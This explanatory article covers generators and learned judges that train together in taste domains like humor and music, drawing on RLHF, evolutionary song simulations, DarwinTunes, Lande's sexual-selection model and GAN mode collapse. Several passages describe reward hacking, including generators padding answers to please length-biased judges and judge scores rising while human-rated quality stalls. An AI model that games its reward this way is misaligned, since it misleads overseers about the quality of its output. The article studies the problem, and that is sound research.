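# Generators and learned judges that train together and drift from human taste

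## How a generator and a learned judge train together

A generator is a machine learning model that produces things like jokes, stories, pictures or songs. A learned judge is a model that scores or ranks the generator's outputs. Engineers use judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, while a judge can score every output of a long training run. Often only the generator learns during the run. In co-training, both models learn, each from data the other helped to produce.

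Co-training has a particular problem in taste domains, which are fields such as humor, literary style and visual aesthetics where quality depends on how people respond and there is no answer key. A generator and a judge that keep adjusting to each other may reach a self-consistent equilibrium, where the generator produces what the judge scores highly and training no longer pushes either to change, regardless of what people think of the result. Research papers often call the generator a policy and the judge a reward model, a critic or a discriminator.

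### One round of training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. To build a model that writes jokes, for example, engineers first teach a language model to follow requests, so that "write a joke about airports" yields a joke. Second, they have it write airport jokes two at a time and ask a person which is funnier. Each answer makes a preference pair, one winning joke and one losing joke, and the judge learns from many of these pairs. Third, the generator writes new jokes, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring jokes more probable. This last step is reinforcement learning because the model learns from a reward, the judge's score, without a correct answer to copy.

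Turning choices into scores takes a small piece of mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use in its usual form. If the judge gives joke A the score R(A) and joke B the score R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

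If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the judge to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

Many current systems use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the reinforcement step. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of math and code, the generator writes eight answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's spread. Suppose four of eight airport jokes score 3 and four score 5. The average is 4 and the spread is 1, so the better jokes get +1 and the worse ones get −1, and each number applies to every word of its joke.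 The generator learns nothing when all eight scores are identical, but it still learns from eight bad jokes with different scores, because the least bad one gets a positive number. The pseudocode in *Creative Priming* (2026) also includes a clipping rule, which limits how much the generator gains from changing an answer's probability in a single update.

Most versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a saved copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximize becomes

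average judge score − β × KL(generator, reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The saved copy is an anchor, meaning an input to the loop that the generator and judge cannot alter. It is a limited one. As *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, the penalty restricts how far the generator can go but does not repair a judge that is out of date or easy to exploit.

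*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as removing the reward model entirely and training the generator on the preference pairs themselves, which makes winning jokes more probable relative to losing ones. A person or a model must still pick the winners, and if a model picks them, the training loop again includes a judge.

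### Frozen judges, renewed judges and closed loops

The simplest arrangement uses a frozen judge, whose weights do not change while the generator trains against it. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes four story generators, one per target author, trained against a fixed scoring system that gives style the most weight. The style judge was adapted from a model for matching texts by meaning, and the paper warns that its scores may still reflect shared words and topics as well as style. Because the judge is frozen, any such flaw would remain throughout training.

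Engineers can instead update the judge with human data. After some rounds of training, people compare new jokes from the current generator, engineers retrain the judge on their choices, and the generator resumes training. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this cycle in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They stress that the generator's output determines what the judge learns from next, and argue that this dependence can lead co-training to settle on a new form of reward hacking. Experimenters often replace the people to save money. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates judge and generator updates in the same way, but a simulator makes the choices.

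In a closed loop, the generator writes jokes, the judge ranks them, and both train on the rankings, so the judge learns only from what the pair produces. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists several methods that update judge and generator jointly, including self-rewarding language models, in which one model acts as both. No new information about human taste enters a fully closed loop, so nothing outside it corrects the judge's initial biases. Language models showed one such bias in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), in which people and models rated answers in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game of funny replies to a prompt. The models rated model-written answers about as highly as the best human answers, while the human raters placed them below the middle tier.

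Freezing the judge is also risky, because it becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. Its preference pairs came from the generator before reinforcement learning, and each update moves the generator further from that point. Ackermann and colleagues report that the judge's score usually keeps rising while quality, as people see it, stalls or falls. They also show why more preference pairs from the original generator may not help. The judge that best fits human choices on the original jokes can never predict human choices on the current jokes better than the judge that best fits those choices, and the two typically tie only before the first update. A judge able to reproduce human taste exactly would avoid this problem, but real judges only approximate that taste, and they do so best on outputs like those in their training data.

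Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. If the current generator is ten times as likely as the original to write each of two jokes, the comparison between them counts a hundred times as much. This method needs no new human labels, and it improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. However, it can't add information about people's preferences for types of jokes that nobody has compared.

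Humor may be especially prone to this problem. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge trained on human ratings of captions from the New Yorker's cartoon contest. When the judge picked the best of several captions from a small language model, Mistral-7B, the share of contests in which the model's captions beat middling human entries rose from 26 to 36 percent. When the model was instead trained against the same judge by reinforcement learning, the judge's scores rose but the win rate stayed about the same, at 25 percent. GPT-4 models decided these contests, so the figures are weak evidence of what people find funny. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Changing a word or two can ruin a caption, so the judge may be wrong about captions that differ only slightly from its training data.

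### Measuring human taste

Showing that a judge has drifted from human taste requires comparing its judgements with those of a named group of people on the same items. The caption contest provides an unusually large set of human judgements. Visitors to its rating page mark each caption funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, worth 3, 2 or 1 points. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 250 million of these ratings on 2.2 million captions. The average rating was 1.2, and even the ten best captions in a contest averaged 1.8, below "somewhat funny".

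Researchers often prefer pairwise choice, in which a judge only picks the better of two items. A common test pairs a caption from a cartoon contest's top ten with one ranked around a thousandth. Paid crowd workers who saw the cartoon picked the higher-ranked caption 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave similar pairs to five experts, including Bob Mankoff, The New Yorker's former cartoon editor. The experts averaged 78 percent, and 62 percent on closer pairs (30th place against 300th). A crowd ranking is therefore stable even though the individual opinions behind it are very noisy. A model can learn this ranking. After fine-tuning on 5,580 caption pairs, GPT-4o reached 82 percent on the easier test. People wrote those captions, so the result does not show how the same judge would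 fare on the output of a generator training against it.

Agreement between raters limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them. If two people agree on 70 percent of joke pairs, a judge that agrees with either of them 70 percent of the time is doing as well as another person would. This limit can be low for humor. In *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7 percent of them, while three people choosing at random between two options would all agree on 25 percent. The study's model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3 percent. Because raters can agree by chance, *HumorRank* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. One model judge agreed with two of the three raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, though the comparison used only 90 pairs.

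*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 4,947 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards. The models chose the human player's card 13 to 18 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, and a predictor trained on human players' own choices managed only 19.8 percent. These low scores are hard to interpret because the data don't show how often two players would agree. Pairs of models agreed with each other in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, partly because they favored similar topics and card positions. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence of agreement with people.

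### Drift, and what it is not

The judge–human gap is the difference between a judge's verdicts and the human standard on the same outputs. Drift is the growth of that gap over training, or the movement of the generator's output away from what the human standard favors. An equivalent change would be easy to spot in arithmetic, because a model that starts giving 54 for seven times eight has become worse by anyone's standard.

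Taste has no fixed standard, because it differs between groups. Zhang and colleagues compared captions by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with the ten best human captions in each contest. Crowd workers preferred the model's captions 35.4 percent of the time, while a former New Yorker editor preferred them 1.6 percent of the time. A generator that moved toward the crowd workers' taste could therefore be moving away from the editor's, and the same training run could count as progress or drift depending on whose ratings the researchers collected. Taste can also change over time, as when people tire of a joke, and a judge that stays the same then no longer matches it.

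An average rating can hide disagreement even within one group. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests and found wide disagreement on many of them. Model judges tracked the average human rating less well on these contested answers. Some of that shortfall is hardly error, because if 13 people prefer one poem and 12 prefer the other, a judge that picks either agrees with about half of them. A claim of drift is strongest when it specifies the group, reports how far its members agree, and shows the gap widening between rounds.

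In the card game, four of the five models drew 31 to 40 percent of their picks from cards about bodily humor, compared with 21 percent for human players. That gap comes from a single measurement of models that were not training. Drift would occur if a joke generator learned from such a judge, the judge retrained on the resulting jokes, and the share of bodily humor rose each round while players' taste stayed the same.

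Mode collapse, in which a generator narrows to a few kinds of output when the target contains many, is different from drift. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They ran the test to challenge Jiang and colleagues, who had described such answers as falling into two clusters, and they also found a long tail of rarer images. Neither team collected human metaphors for comparison, so we don't know how much narrower the models are than people. Narrowing also doesn't imply drift, since readers might like the river every time they meet it, and a generator could drift while its output stays as varied as ever.

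Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the quality the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence of a familiar example, in which generators pad their answers when judges have come to associate length with quality. The New Yorker expert gave wordiness as a reason for rejecting the model's captions, so a caption writer that padded its jokes for such a judge would raise its score while making the captions worse by his standard. Reward hacking can cause drift, but a judge and a generator could also drift without it, by moving together toward a coherent style of comedy that few people enjoy.

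An experiment can directly address drift under co-training only if the generator and judge both learn, the output belongs to a taste domain, and people rate that output. Few experiments meet all three conditions. Fettach and colleagues have human choices in a taste domain but trained neither a generator nor a judge. The authorial-style experiment trained generators in a taste domain against a fixed judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* updates both the generator and the judge but uses a simulator instead of human raters. An experiment with a fixed judge cannot show two learners settling on a shared standard, and one outside taste domains may avoid the problem of human disagreement altogether. An experiment without human ratings can show that the generator and judge agree, but not how far their shared standard is from anyone's taste.

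## Simulated singers and critics with no human in the loop

Gregory Werner and Peter Todd ran an early experiment in which a generator and a judge both change. In *Too Many Love Songs* (1997), simulated male animals (the generator) sing, females (the judge) choose mates by their songs, and the children inherit both songs and tastes. Todd and Werner returned to the model in *Frankensteinian Methods for Evolutionary Music Composition* (1999), and Todd described it at length in a chapter of Wallin, Merker and Brown's *The Origins of Music* (2000). The songs are melodies, which people judge by taste, but no listeners rated them, so the experiment meets two of the three conditions for studying drift under co-training.

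Other researchers had already tried judges that do not change. In 1995 Lee Spector and Adam Alpern trained a neural network to recognize good continuations of Charlie Parker's saxophone melodies, then evolved small programs that answered one bar of music with another. After a single generation, the network gave one program a very high score for answering a plain bar of eight notes with 35 very short notes that jumped across three octaves. Spector and Alpern blamed a training set that was far too small. Todd concluded more broadly that evolution is very good at finding the weaknesses of a scoring rule. Human listeners can respond by changing what they listen for, and he and Werner wanted to know whether simulated listeners that also change would keep songs varied. They were trying to explain why some animals have so many songs (a brown thrasher can sing more than 2,000), not to please human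 listeners.

### How the songs and tastes evolved

In Werner and Todd's simulation, each male's genes encode a song of 32 notes drawn from 24 pitches. Each female's genes encode a 24-by-24 table of how likely she expects each pitch to be after any given pitch. Werner and Todd gave the first males random songs and calculated the first females' tables from simple folk tunes, so the females' tastes initially somewhat resembled human ones.

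In each generation, every female hears a random group of males, her "courting choir", and has one child with the male whose song scores highest. The child inherits a mix of both parents' genes, with some mutation. A male may father many children or none. The program then removes about a third of the population at random to bring it back to its original size. Each run had 1,000 individuals and lasted 1,000 generations, with choirs of either two or twenty males.

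Werner and Todd compared three rules for scoring songs. Suppose a female expects G to follow C 75 percent of the time and E to follow C 15 percent of the time. Under local scoring, she adds up her expectations for every step in the song, so each move from C to G adds 0.75 and each move from C to E adds 0.15. Under global scoring, she compares how often each step occurs in the whole song with how often she expects it, so the score for moving from C to G is highest when G follows C exactly 75 percent of the time.

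Under surprise scoring, a step's score is the probability of the note the female most expected minus the probability of the note she heard. C–E now scores 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 and C–G scores zero. Miranda and Todd (2007) explain in *Computational Evolutionary Musicology* that a song has to build up an expectation before it can violate one, so random notes do not automatically score well. A female who expected all 24 pitches equally could never be surprised.

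In some runs, daughters received exact copies of their mothers' tables, so the females acted as a fixed judge. In the others, the females' tastes evolved along with the songs.

### What happened to speed and variety

Werner and Todd measured the speed of change by taking the most common note at each of the 32 positions and counting how many positions changed between generations. Songs changed fastest when females sought surprise. Evolving tastes also sped up change, mainly in combination with surprise. Choir size had the largest effect, with songs changing much faster when females chose between two males than when they chose among twenty. Todd tentatively suggests that a female with twenty candidates can find a song very close to what she wants, so songs and tastes reach a self-consistent equilibrium sooner and there is little pressure on either to change.

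Variety followed a similar pattern. With surprise scoring, evolving tastes and choirs of two, most songs still differed from the population's most common song in about 20 of 32 notes after 1,000 generations, compared with about 31 for a random song. With global scoring, fixed tastes and choirs of twenty, most songs were within three notes of the most common one by generation 150. Local scoring produced something close to mode collapse, with songs often becoming one repeated note or two alternating notes. Because local scoring rates each step separately, a song can score well by repeating the most expected steps.

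The two accounts of the experiment differ slightly on the effects of surprise. Werner and Todd wrote in their 1997 abstract that females' desire for surprise led to the greatest variety and the highest rate of innovation. In Todd's chapter, surprise clearly speeds up change between generations but has little consistent effect on variety within a generation. Evolving tastes had a clearer effect on variety within a generation. Under surprise scoring, songs typically differed from the most common one in about 18 notes when tastes evolved and about 11 when they did not. Surprise could also split a population, as in one run with choirs of twenty, where two tight clusters of songs formed between generations 600 and 800.

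None of these measurements involves human taste. Todd wrote that once evolution began, "any hope of the population's aesthetics matching human aesthetics would quickly be lost", and that he and Werner therefore couldn't judge progress by listening. This expectation is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Their charts compare songs only with other songs, so they show how far the population moved but not whether it moved away from what people like. Comparing each generation's tables with the original folk-tune table would have given a rough answer without any listeners.

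The folk tunes were also the only human material in the system, and they entered it only once. In *On Computational Models of the Evolution of Music*, Miranda, Kirby and Todd asked whether musical expectations could arise without such a starting point. In their example, five software agents took turns singing and imitating short tunes, and the singer judged each imitation against the tunes it already knew. Over 5,000 interactions, the agents built up a shared repertoire of about eight tunes and imitated one another successfully almost all the time. Because no outside standard favored those tunes over others, the success rate measures only agreement within the group and would have been just as high if people disliked the tunes.

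### DarwinTunes, where people did the choosing

*Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) ran a similar evolutionary process with human listeners in place of the simulated females. The program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 eight-second musical loops. Visitors to a website rated loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". After listeners had rated a batch of 20, the program paired the ten best, mixed their code, added random mutations and replaced the whole batch with new loops. The experiment ran for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners. Inside Science reported 85,533 ratings for 50,480 loops, or fewer than two ratings per loop. Each choice of parents therefore rested on very little evidence, but a weak, steady preference can still have a large effect over hundreds of generations.

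Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* reports a separate test of whether the music had improved, in which people rated loops from different generations without knowing which generation each came from. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then leveled off. This test applied one human standard to the whole run, whereas a change in the ratings collected along the way could have come from a change in the audience.

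The leveling off came mostly from good loops producing worse offspring, and had little to do with listeners running out of things to want. MacCallum and colleagues found this using the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into a part due to which parents reproduce and a part due to how their offspring differ from them. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* (2012) reports that the loops had not reached the estimated peak of appeal for the two features the researchers measured, clear chords and complex rhythms. The biologist Chris Adami, whose commentary the BEACON Center summarized, thought that mixing two parents was probably breaking up combinations of rhythm and harmony that worked well together.

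DarwinTunes meets a different pair of conditions from the singing males. It has a changing generator in a taste domain and human ratings of the output, but because people were the judges, there was no learned judge to drift. The two experiments also encode music differently and use different population sizes, so the comparison is loose, not controlled. Still, they show that random variation and selection can move music toward a human standard when people do the selecting, and that without people the same process can produce constant novelty that nobody has any reason to like.

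Even here, the standard was the taste of a particular group. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the loops sounded like electronic dance music and that the site may have attracted "a whole lot of little ravers". *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review of musical evolution, notes that the loops' harmony and rhythm approached the norms of Western pop.

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, also objected that DarwinTunes made its changes at random, whereas human musicians change tunes in directions that suit their own minds. In experiments where people learned artificial languages from one another, the languages became more like real ones even though nobody selected the better versions. A generator's own biases can therefore shape the outcome as much as the judge's choices. The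 same could be true of a language model, which doesn't produce jokes at random.

### Fisher's runaway and Lande's line

The theory behind the singing males comes from biology. Charles Darwin proposed that females' choices could produce ornaments such as the peacock's tail. *Love songs and serenades*, a review of music and romantic relationships, notes that the preferred trait in his theory could be completely arbitrary. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Ronald Fisher explained how such a preference could spread.

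Suppose some females prefer males with long tails. They mate with long-tailed males, and their children tend to inherit genes for both long tails and the preference, so the two sets of genes become statistically associated. Whenever a long-tailed male has many children, he also spreads genes for preferring long tails, which makes long tails even more attractive in the next generation. The preference can spread this way without any benefit of its own. Fisher expected the process to accelerate until the harm a long tail did to survival outweighed its advantage in mating.

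Russell Lande turned this argument into equations in *Models of Speciation by Sexual Selection on Polygenic Traits* (1981). His model follows the average tail length of males and the average length that females prefer:

change in average tail length = ½ × G × β

change in average preference = ½ × B × β

β is the strength of selection on male tails through both survival and mating. G is the genetic variance in tail length, meaning how much males differ because of their genes. B is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, which measures the association Fisher described. The factors of one half appear because selection acts only on males. In this model, being choosy does not reduce females' survival or reproduction, so their preferences change only as a by-product of selection on males.

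Everything stops when β is zero, which happens when the pull of mating exactly balances the pull of survival. In one version of the model, that balance is

(preferred length − actual length) / v = (actual length − best length for survival) / w

where v and w measure how tolerant females and natural selection are of tails that miss their targets. Suppose v and w are equal and a 10-centimeter tail is best for survival. If females prefer 20 centimeters, tails settle at 15. If they prefer 30, tails settle at 20. Each possible preference has its own resting point, and together these points form a line of equilibria. Natural selection has a favorite tail length, but nothing in the model favors one point on the line over another.

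Whether a population returns to the line after a disturbance depends on B/G, which is how much preference changes for each centimeter of change in tail length. Along the line, each extra centimeter of tail requires preference to increase by 1 + v/w centimeters, or 2 centimeters when v and w are equal. If B/G is smaller than that, preference changes too little to sustain the disturbance, and the population returns to the line, usually at a new point. If B/G is larger, preference increases more than the line requires, which strengthens selection for longer tails and drives the population further from the line. The runaway can also go toward ever shorter tails.

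The stable case may be more relevant to taste than the runaway. Random changes in gene frequencies keep moving a finite population along the line of equilibria, and nothing pushes it back to where it started. Two isolated populations of one species can therefore evolve different ornaments and tastes, with each population's tastes well matched to its ornaments. Lande was interested in this divergence because it might help create new species.

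Werner and Todd's simulations are even less constrained than Lande's birds, because no song makes a male more likely to die. Under global scoring, songs and tastes can match at almost any point in the range of possible songs. Under surprise scoring, females never prefer exactly what they expect, so a song that perfectly matches their expectations fails, and the population is much less likely to settle.

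### A toy model of a pair with no anchor

A few lines of arithmetic show how a similar line of equilibria can arise in co-training. The following toy model is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from an experiment. Imagine that jokes differ in only one respect, such as the amount of wordplay, and that a particular group of people likes the amount marked 0 best. The generator g starts at 0, and the judge j starts with a mistaken preference for 1. In each round, the generator moves 0.3 of the way toward the judge, and the judge moves 0.1 of the way toward the generator:

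new g = g + 0.3 × (j − g)

new j = j + 0.1 × (g − j)

Both updates use the values from the previous round. The last column below shows how the generator changes if the judge stays frozen at 1.

| Round | Generator | Judge | Gap between them | Generator with frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
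| 6 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the two moves close 40 percent of the gap each round, so less than 5 percent remains after six rounds. The generator and judge are then at almost the same point, three-quarters of the way from human taste to the judge's original mistake.

The pair settles at 0.75 because the quantity 0.1g + 0.3j never changes. In each round the generator's move adds 0.1 × 0.3 × (j − g) to it, and the judge's move subtracts the same amount. The quantity starts at 0.3, so when g and j become equal, their common value must be 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The human standard is not part of this calculation. Any point where the generator and judge agree is an equilibrium, and their starting positions and learning speeds determine which one they reach. The slower learner has more influence over the result, so if the two speeds were swapped and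 the judge moved faster, the pair would settle at 0.25.

So far, co-training looks better than freezing the judge, which leads the generator all the way to 1. Random errors in the judge's updates change this result, and such errors would occur if the judge learned from small or noisy batches of comparisons. If the errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.1, an error of that size changes the conserved quantity by 0.03 and moves the settled point by 0.03/0.4, or 0.075. No later step corrects this shift, but independent errors partly cancel, so after n rounds the settled point has typically moved by about 0.075 times the square root of n, which is 0.75 after 100 rounds and 1.5 after 400.

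A frozen judge doesn't change, so its error stays the same size. After about 80 rounds, the co-trained pair's typical (root-mean-square) distance from human taste exceeds the frozen judge's distance of 1. By chance, some pairs will drift toward 0, which represents human taste, but they won't stay there. The generator and judge typically remain within about 0.125 of each other even as they drift. An engineer who checked only how highly the judge scored the generator's output would think training was going well, because only human ratings can reveal the drift.

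The pair drifts much faster when the judge rewards novelty. Suppose the judge's target is always one unit beyond the generator's current output. The gap between judge and generator then settles at 0.25, and both move away at a steady 0.075 per round, even with no random error. After 100 rounds they have traveled about ten times as far as random error alone would typically take them. This is a crude version of surprise scoring, which can push songs in many directions at once, but it shows why a judge that rewards novelty may never settle. Even a weak, steady pull from human ratings would change all of these results.

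### Where the biological comparison fails

One difference is that ornaments and choosiness can harm real birds. A long tail can make a bird easier to catch, and a female who inspects many males uses time and energy she could use elsewhere. These harms limit how far ornaments and tastes can go, and the effort of choosing could also favor some points on Lande's line over others. Birds' senses matter too. Endler and Basolo (1998) review theories in which existing sensory biases help determine which signals succeed. Real songs seem to have limits. In The Conversation's *How do individuals choose their mates?*, researchers report that songs evolved faster in species whose males attract several mates, but tended to move back toward the middle after becoming very simple or very elaborate.

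A language model has no survival penalty for writing an odd joke. The closest equivalent is a penalty for moving away from a saved copy of the generator, which exists only if engineers add it. A judge with strange preferences isn't less likely to survive either, although engineers may discard it if they notice.

The learning process also differs. Evolution tries random variations and keeps the ones that do well. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates which small changes to a model's weights should improve its score and makes those changes directly. DarwinTunes stalled mainly because good loops did not pass on their qualities intact. Scientific American gives two likely reasons: mixing two parents may have broken up good combinations, or random mutation may have easily spoiled pleasing loops. Gradient descent involves neither process, so the stall is poor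 evidence that a co-trained language model would stop improving or stop drifting. There is also no way to convert 600 generations of loops into a number of training steps.

The link between generator and judge doesn't fully carry over either. In Lande's model it comes from genes that are inherited together, and taste stops changing as soon as selection on males stops. A learned judge changes whenever engineers train it on new data, so the runaway condition B/G has no direct counterpart in co-training. The toy model's judge moves toward the generator by assumption. A real judge might instead become more extreme in its original preferences, depending on who or what labels the new examples. *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles* describes a mathematical model closer to machine learning in this respect, because its composers and listeners both learn from existing music.

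The biggest difference may be pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it to please a judge. Werner and Todd's males started with random notes, and their females started with only the frequencies with which one pitch followed another in some folk tunes. A modern generator and judge both start with a lot of information about what people write and some about what they enjoy. In the toy model, this would put them closer to 0 at the start. A judge that began at 0.2 instead of 1 would bring the pair to rest at 0.15. But pretraining happens before the loop begins, so it doesn't reduce later errors. With the same random error in each update, this pair would wander as far from its resting point as the original pair did from its own.

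## Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains a generator and a judge together, but unlike Werner and Todd's critics, its judge receives real examples, such as photographs or human paintings, alongside the generator's output at every step. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs as a way to imitate a set of data. Their best-known failures are narrow output and endless cycling, and both occur even though the judge keeps receiving real examples.

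### The adversarial game

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an output such as a picture. The judge, D, gives each picture x a probability D(x) that it came from the training data. The two models push the same quantity in opposite directions:

V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

The judge's updates raise V by moving its probabilities toward 1 for real pictures and toward 0 for generated ones. The generator's updates lower V by making pictures that the judge is more likely to classify as real.

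In each round, the program first updates the judge on a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones. It then generates another batch and updates the generator using the judge's response. The generator never receives a real picture, so all its information about human work comes through the judge.

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible judge for any given generator:

D(x) = share of x in the real data / (share of x in the real data + share of x in the generator's output)

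Suppose portraits make up 10 percent of the human paintings and 30 percent of the generated ones, and the judge treats all portraits alike. A portrait then scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. A landscape scores 1 if the generator never makes landscapes, so the generator gains by making fewer portraits and more landscapes. When all the shares match, every picture scores 0.5. "Generative Adversarial Nets" proved that this match is the game's only optimum if both models are flexible enough. Lande's model of birds has a whole line of possible equilibria, but here the human data determine a single one.

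That proof assumes that the judge is optimal at every step and that training can directly adjust how often the generator produces each output. In practice, training adjusts the weights of neural networks, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the convergence result does not apply in that case.

The anchor is also a limited guide to taste, because a GAN's judge learns to tell training pictures from generated ones and gets no information about which pictures people like. A perfect GAN trained on dull paintings would produce dull paintings, with each kind as common as it was in the training data. A collection of human work reflects taste only to the extent that someone chose the work for its quality.

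### Why the pair can circle the answer

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two numbers. In their Dirac-GAN, every real example sits at 0 on a number line, and the generator places all its output at one point, θ. The judge gives a point x the suspicion score ψ × x, so its only parameter is the slope ψ. Its updates raise suspicion wherever the generator currently is, and the generator moves toward lower suspicion. In a linear version with a learning rate of 0.5, the updates are

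new θ = θ − 0.5 × ψ

new ψ = ψ + 0.5 × θ

The table starts the generator at 1 and the judge at 0. Its last two columns add a penalty on the judge's slope.

| Step | Generator θ | Judge ψ | Generator θ, with penalty | Judge ψ, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 8 | −2.06 | −1.31 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

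Without the penalty, the judge's slope keeps growing while the generator is above 0. The slope is therefore steepest when the generator reaches 0, the right answer, and pushes the generator past that point. The generator turns back only after the slope has shrunk and changed sign.

With infinitely small steps, the pair would travel in a circle because θ² + ψ² would stay constant. With steps of ordinary size, the pair spirals outward, and each step in the table multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1.25. Mescheder and colleagues found that when the two models take turns instead of updating together, the pair moves in stable loops and gets no closer to the answer.

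The rotation occurs because nothing pushes the judge's slope, ψ, back to zero. Once the generator is at 0, real and generated examples are in the same place and get the same score whatever the slope, so flattening it doesn't increase the quantity the judge maximizes. Subtracting (γ/2) × ψ² from that quantity fixes this by penalizing steep slopes. The table uses γ = 2, the value at which the rotation disappears in this version, and the judge's update becomes new ψ = 0.5 × θ. In a full-sized network, the penalty applies to how sharply the judge's score changes around real examples. Adding random noise to the examples also stabilizes training.

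Mescheder and colleagues proved that a generator and judge trained with a penalty will converge if they start near the solution and the generator can reproduce the data. When they trained image generators without the penalty, the generators soon suffered mode collapse, while the penalized ones trained stably. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that RpGAN, a newer type of GAN, also cycles instead of converging without such a penalty.

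In a generative adversarial network, the judge learns to separate generated examples from real ones. This is almost the reverse of the toy model in the previous section, where the judge moved toward the generator. The generator and judge may therefore never agree, but they keep oscillating around the human data.

### How a generator narrows

A similar chase can produce mode collapse. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a generator facing a fixed judge does best by producing only the single output the judge scores highest. Each generator update is therefore a small step toward producing only that output. The judge then learns to score it lower, and the generator moves on to another. For example, the generator might paint portraits while they score best, then switch to landscapes once the judge has learned to score portraits lower,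 and it may never paint both at the same time.

Metz and colleagues trained a standard generator on data in eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned in 2014 of a related failure, "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains for too long without an update to the judge can turn many different random inputs into the same output.

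People are poor at spotting this failure. In a test on small color photographs, Metz and colleagues saw no obvious difference in visual quality between models that differed in variety. Dropping rare kinds of picture can even make samples look better, because the generator concentrates on the common kinds. A rater who judges one picture at a time could therefore prefer a collapsed generator.

Researchers measure variety directly with a dataset called stacked MNIST. Each image contains three handwritten digits, one in each color channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. After training, a separate program identifies the digits in about 26,000 generated images and counts the combinations that appear at least once. The table gives average counts from three papers. In the first two columns of results, the judge is a quarter or half the size of the generator. The last column uses a common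 image network called DCGAN.

| Training method | Counts from | Quarter-size judge | Half-size judge | DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Metz and colleagues | 31 | 628 | – |
| Unrolled, 10 steps | Metz and colleagues | 327 | 817 | – |
| Standard | *VEEGAN* (2017) | – | – | 99 |
| Unrolled | *VEEGAN* | – | – | 49 |
| Standard | Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN* | 79 | 488 | 79 |
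| Packed, 2 images | Lin and colleagues | 485 | 841 | 1,000 |
| Packed, 4 images | Lin and colleagues | 667 | 820 | 1,000 |

With unrolling, before each generator update, the program calculates how the judge would change over its next few updates (ten in the table) and includes that response when adjusting the generator. This discourages the generator from producing only portraits, because the calculation already accounts for the judge becoming more likely to mark portraits as fake. Each extra step of lookahead requires more computation.

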